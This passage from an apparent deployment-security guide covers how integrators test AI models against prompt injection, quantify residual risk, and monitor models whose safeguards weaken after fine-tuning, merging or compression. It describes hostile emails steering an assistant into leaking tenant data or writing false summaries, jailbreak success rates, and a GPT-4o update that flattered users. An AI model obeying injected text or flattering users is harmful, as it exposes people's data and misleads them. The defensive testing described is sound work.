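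The testers then run an adaptive attack on a copy of the assembled system that has the real instructions, tools, filters and permissions, but invented data and dummy accounts. For each harmful outcome in the integrator's threat model, they try every route by which outside text can enter, and they continue until they have used up a budget fixed in advance. They also run ordinary tasks to see how much the defences interfere with normal use. For every failed attack, they record whether the model, a filter, the enforcement point or a person stopped it. The integrator needs this record to tell which layer's failure would do the most damage.

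Finally, the integrator assumes that an attacker fully controls the model and tests the enforcement points on their own. To do this, the integrator replaces the model with a short program that requests harmful actions directly, such as opening another customer's file, sending a permitted message with confidential text in it, or making 1,000 small payments in place of one large one. If even one forbidden action gets through, the integrator has to fix the defect before launch, because the enforcement points are ordinary software and an attacker can repeat the action at will.

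This last test also works for predictive models. A bank can replace its fraud model with a program that approves every payment, then replay last year's known frauds and add up the money that would have left the bank before another rule stopped the fraud. The total shows how much the bank depends on the model.

The test should also cover the human approvers. The integrator can plant 100 harmful requests among the ordinary ones over several weeks and count how many the approvers let through. It should tell staff beforehand that such tests happen, but not when.

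### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A letting agency builds an assistant that summarises incoming emails and writes and sends replies. The model's supplier reports no successes in 300 fixed injection attempts. The agency reproduces that result, then runs its own adaptive test on the assembled system. In that test, 12 of 200 attempts make the assistant send tenants' data to an outsider. Such gaps between the results of fixed and adaptive attacks are common.

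The agency can estimate the remaining risk with a simple product:

expected harmful outcomes per month = N × p × m

N is the number of hostile inputs a month, p is the share of those inputs that manipulate the model, and m is the share of manipulated actions that the later controls miss. The agency expects 50 hostile emails a month and estimates from its test that p is 6 per cent.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Harmful sends a month |
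| --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant sends replies by itself | 50 × 0.06 | 3 |
| A person approves each reply and misses one harmful request in ten | 50 × 0.06 × 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Software blocks every recipient who isn't on an approved list | The success rate no longer matters | None to unapproved recipients |

Approval cuts the number of incidents by 90 per cent, but the remaining 0.3 a month still amounts to between three and four a year, and the chance of a year without one is about 3 per cent. The recipient rule blocks this route even if the model follows the instructions in every hostile email it reads. The rule fails only if the software has a defect or the recipient list contains an address the attacker controls, such as a tenant's hijacked mailbox.

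A hostile email could still make the assistant write a false summary, such as one saying that a landlord has approved a plumber's invoice. The recipient rule doesn't apply because the summary goes to an employee. If these attacks also succeed 6 per cent of the time, the agency should expect three false summaries a month. The true rate may be higher because the attacker doesn't need the model to use a tool. The agency should therefore test summaries separately, and it can also require staff to open the original email before they pay or sign anything.

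Each number in the product is uncertain. With 12 successes in 200, the true success rate could plausibly be from 3 to 10 per cent, which gives between 1.5 and 5 manipulated replies a month. The 50 hostile emails are a guess, and treating each as a skilled attack probably overstates the risk, since most phishing emails are written to deceive people. But a single determined attacker could send 500 in a week. The approvers' miss rate may also be too low, because an attack subtle enough to get past the model may also get past a person. If approvers miss half of the manipulated replies, the agency should expect 1.5 harmful sends a month instead of 0.3.

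The agency needs a limit on the worst single loss as well as on the average loss. If a typical harmful send costs €5,000, then 0.3 harmful sends a month would cost an average of €1,500 a month, which the agency might accept. But one reply with every tenant's bank details attached could put the agency out of business.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) shows why the worst case needs separate attention. Its method rates the feasibility of each attack technique in the ATLAS catalogue from 0 to 3, based on evidence that particular controls exist. Huang, Halak and Kang recalculated the ratings for KServe, an open-source project, as if a group of its controls were at full strength. The overall risk index fell from 198 to 184, but the worst single technique remained as feasible as before because the controls against it were outside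 the group. The method doesn't estimate how often attacks occur, so it complements the calculation above. It always produces the same ratings from the same evidence and rules, which makes it useful for comparing a system before and after a change.

### Which missing field would change which decision

If the agency's supplier provided only the sentence about 300 fixed attempts, the other fields of its security documentation would be empty. The table lists what those fields might have contained and what the agency would then have done differently.

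| Missing field | An answer that would matter | What the agency would change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version and configuration tested | Full-precision weights, while the agency runs a 4-bit copy | Compare the copy with the original first |
| Threat model | The attacker never saw a reply | Stop automatic replies to strangers, which would show attackers how each attempt went |
| Attacks run and omitted | Attachments not tested | Keep attachments away from the model until it has tested them |
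| Attempts and budget | One email per scenario | Test repeated attempts and limit emails per sender |
| Results with uncertainty | The 300 attempts covered only 30 scenarios | Read the zero as much weaker evidence and test more scenarios |
| Defences active, and who operates them | A filter on the supplier's servers | Add a filter, if it runs the weights itself |
| Known successful attacks | Instructions split across two messages | Start the adaptive test there |
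| Training-data and modification history | Fine-tuning by an unnamed contractor | Choose another model, or give this one no sending rights |
| Conditions under which results lapse | Every monthly update | Stay on one version, or budget for monthly tests |
| Contact for reporting vulnerabilities | None | Prepare a replacement before launch |

The recipient rule would be necessary whatever the answers were. They mostly affect what the agency tests and which features it switches on, so a small integrator with no answers can still launch a restricted product.

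### When to refuse the model

A high attack success rate isn't always a reason to refuse a model. A model that obeys half of all hidden instructions may be acceptable for sorting newsletters. The integrator should refuse the model for a given task in any of these cases:

- The expected loss or the worst single loss stays above the integrator's limit, and no enforcement point can block it.
- An attacker would gain by falsifying the model's answer itself, and nobody will check that answer before someone acts on it.
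- The integrator can't reproduce the supplier's result, and the supplier can't explain why.
- The supplier won't identify the version or permit adaptive tests, and the product has access to money or confidential data.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a similar decision for organisations that reuse a fine-tuned model without a full account of its training. They can deploy, block or patch the model. A patched model is a new configuration, so the integrator has to repeat the attack tests on it before deploying it.

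### What fine-tuning does to safeguards

Integrators often modify models themselves. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn, according to Help Net Security, that fine-tuning, merging (combining the weights of several models) or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its task performance. Research from 2025 and 2026 supports the warning, although the effect varies a lot between models and modification sometimes strengthens protections.

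Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned three open-weight models on harmless examples of web browsing. They gave the models useful and harmful tasks before and after fine-tuning. The table shows the results.

| Model | Useful tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
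| GLM-4-9B | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |

Hahm and colleagues describe this as a loss of safety, but only Llama refused less often afterwards. The other two refused slightly more, so they probably completed more harmful tasks because they had become better at using websites. The danger to an integrator is the same, but a test that counts only refusals would have missed it in those two models. Fine-tuning also changed models behind an online service. After fine-tuning on programming tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash carried out 78 per cent of harmful coding tasks, up from 50, and its refusals fell from 20 to 3 per cent.

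Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training examples look harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites research in which harmless examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematics did the most damage. The supplier can't measure this effect in the integrator's own copy, so whoever does the fine-tuning is usually best placed to test for it, as *SafeTune* (2026) points out.

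Tests run only with a model's reasoning on can miss damage caused by fine-tuning. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model answered test questions about as well when three quarters of the advice was harmful as when all of it was correct. With reasoning off, its answers grew steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An integrator that tests with reasoning on and later switches it off to save money could therefore release behaviour it never tested. Kaplan used two small models and caused the damage deliberately, so the size of the effect in ordinary products is unknown, but testing both settings takes little extra work.

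### What merging and compression do

Developers merge models to add a skill without further training. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 120 merged models, built from three open-weight bases, with fixed harmful requests, then attacked a selection of them. With a mathematics skill added, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both looked safe on the fixed requests, which succeeded about 10 per cent of the time or less in most configurations. When the researchers tried six public jailbreak templates on each request, they succeeded 66 to 76 per cent of the time against the Qwen merges and 22 to 24 per cent against the Llama merges.

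The merged models largely inherited this weakness from their base model. An automated attack also doubled the success rate against the original Qwen model, from 24 to 48 per cent. Merging did do harm when the added model had lost its refusals or when the base was already weak, as Mistral-7B was. The integrator should therefore attack the base model as well as the merged one, to learn whether a different base would solve the problem.

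Results on compression, usually by quantisation, are the most contradictory. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, but refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. Q5_K_M, a format that compresses less, never changed the refusal rate by more than three points.

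In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) found that compressing a model to 4 bits can make it either more or less likely to produce harmful content. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreaks 10 points less often than the original, but refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 6 points more often when the tester had already written the first words of a compliant reply. Kadadekar had found that Llama-3.2-3B refused 21 to 23 points less often after compression. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different compression methods. Kaya's experiments suggest that the method matters, because the direction of each shift depended on the exact rounding errors. An integrator therefore can't predict the effect from the number of bits.

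General performance is also a poor guide. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) compressed Qwen3-4B to 4 bits. Its score for following explicit instructions fell by one point, but its compliance with requests to deceive rose by 11 points and its compliance with other harmful requests rose by about 4. With 300 prompts per test, the 4-point rise may be due to chance. Some ordinary abilities got worse, and success on real users' requests fell by 8 points, so a broader quality test might have raised suspicion.

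Graders can mistake a damaged model's incoherent replies for compliance with harmful requests. When Agnihotri and colleagues compressed a model with 1.7 billion parameters, its apparent compliance rose by 21 points, but 42 per cent of its replies were incoherent. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) warns that safety judgements of incoherent replies are unreliable. Testers should count these replies separately, because fixing them requires a better copy of the model rather than another filter.

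These studies give an integrator good reason to test the exact copy of the model it will run. Most relied on automatic graders, and all used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they don't show how much a larger model loses.

### Hosted models that change without notice

Customers of an online service may face the same problem even if they change nothing. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compares tests of ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025, run through the same interface under the same model name. In August, the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour (such as encouraging a delusion) as positive behaviour. In October, the ratio was reversed. The comparison covers only 14 prompts. The change was an improvement, but customers would have had no more control over a deterioration.

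Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, offer a cheap way to notice such changes. Some services return the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest next tokens, on a logarithmic scale. The researchers repeatedly send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and average each token's log probability over several requests. For n tokens, with averages aᵢ in the earlier sample and bᵢ in the later one, they calculate

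S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

The values vary a little even when nothing has changed, so the researchers mix the two samples, split them at random many times and calculate S for each split. If the original S is larger than nearly all the random ones, the service has probably changed.

On test models, this method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 hosted models from ten providers for more than four months. They found nine likely changes among 14 models at Fireworks, or about two per model per year. At Chutes, they found 11 among 71 models, or fewer than one per model per year.

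The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, so an alarm is a reason to test but doesn't prove there is a problem. It also depends on access to the probabilities, which the researchers got from only 23 per cent of the models they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Without the probabilities, an integrator can repeat a fixed set of questions every day and compare the answers.

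A provider might secretly send a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a method for detecting this. It looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write, since an honest change of settings usually shifts all the answers together.

Changes can also come from inside the supplier. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. A contract that requires notice of changes wouldn't have helped, because the people responsible for giving notice may not have known about the changes.

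### When to retest, and how to compare

The table shows which of the three tests to repeat after each kind of change. The choices are judgements based on what each change can affect.

| Change | Reproduce a result | Attack the assembled system | Test the controls alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New model version, fine-tuning, merging or compression | Yes | Yes | No |
| New instructions, filter or reasoning setting | No | Yes | No |
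| New tool, data source or permission | No | Yes | Yes |
| Update to the enforcement software | No | No | Yes |
| Alarm from monitoring a hosted model | Yes | If the result has changed | No |
| Newly published attack, or an incident | No | Yes, starting with that attack | If the attack got past a control |
| Expiry date in the supplier's documentation | Yes | Yes | No |

An assistant that learns from its users needs adaptive tests at fixed intervals, since it changes without anyone releasing a new version. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) found that personal assistants of this kind became less resistant to indirect prompt injection as they learned. Operators can also reset the assistant's memory between tests.

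To compare two versions of a model, the integrator should give both the same prompts and look at the cases where they differ. In Kaya's test of Llama-3.2-3B with 400 jailbreak prompts, there were 54 prompts where only the original complied and 13 where only the 4-bit copy did. The copy's compliance rate was therefore about 10 percentage points lower, (54 − 13) / 400, although the outcome changed on 67 prompts.

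Some outcomes change by chance. Kaya also tested 8-bit copies, which barely differ from the originals, and the grader's verdict still changed on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts, with no clear shift in the overall rate. A single prompt that used to fail and now succeeds is therefore weak evidence that a new version is worse. The integrator can measure this variation by comparing the old version with itself, which Kaplan calls a null test. Kaplan found that most of the noise came from the model's variability, so adding questions improves the measurement more than improving the grader does.

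To conclude that the results have not changed, the integrator should decide before the test how large a shift it would tolerate, such as 5 points, and collect enough prompts to rule out a larger one. Each retest also needs new adaptive attacks.

### What to log and when to raise an alarm

The logs should let an investigator reconstruct any harmful action. The integrator needs to record the enforcement point's decisions, the model version, the instructions and settings in use, the source of everything the model read, and who approved each action and how quickly. Emails and documents contain personal data, so the integrator can store a hash and a link to the original instead of a second copy, and delete old records on a schedule.

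The thresholds below are starting points for the letting agency, again with invented figures.

| Signal | Threshold | First response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The recipient rule blocks a message | 8 in a month | Read the emails behind them and look for a common sender |
| The model requests a decoy file that no task needs | 1 | Cut off the model's tools |
| A harmful message leaves the company | 1 | Start the incident plan |
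| Approvers decide too quickly | Median below 5 seconds | Send them fewer requests and repeat the planted test |
| A hosted model's probabilities shift | 2 alarms in a row | Reproduce the supplier's result |

The first threshold is based on the estimate of three manipulated replies a month. If that estimate is right, eight or more manipulated replies would occur by chance in about one month in 84. After a few months, the agency should replace the estimate with its own records. It should also send the assistant a harmless test injection every week, because a month without alarms could mean that the logging has stopped.

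### Incidents, rollback and withdrawal

When an alarm proves genuine, the integrator should first revoke the model's credentials at the enforcement point so that it can no longer act. The assistant can often keep drafting text for people to send. The integrator should then preserve the logs, search for the same hostile text in other mailboxes and in the assistant's memory, find out what information left the company, and report the attack to the supplier. It should remove the hostile text before restoring the tools, because otherwise the model may read the instruction again and repeat the action.

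Returning to an earlier version helps if an update caused the problem. An integrator that runs its own copy can do this if it has kept the old weights, tokeniser, instructions and settings together. A customer of an online service depends on the supplier to do it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside evaluations found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Customers couldn't have undone that update in ChatGPT themselves.

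Rolling back does not help if the old version has the same weakness, so the integrator also needs a replacement. This could be a model from another supplier that has already passed the adaptive test, a simpler product without tools, or staff who do the work by hand. The enforcement point should not depend on any one model's format, or the integrator would have to rebuild its controls during an incident. Rehearsing the switch twice a year will show how long it takes.

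Sometimes the supplier withdraws the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that halting downloads can slow the spread of a dangerous open-weight model, but nobody can recall copies already downloaded. The integrator therefore has to find its own copies, including backups, compressed versions and fine-tuned versions. The model may also be inside products the integrator bought from others. The integrator should revoke every credential the copies used, keep one isolated copy if investigators need it, and delete the rest.
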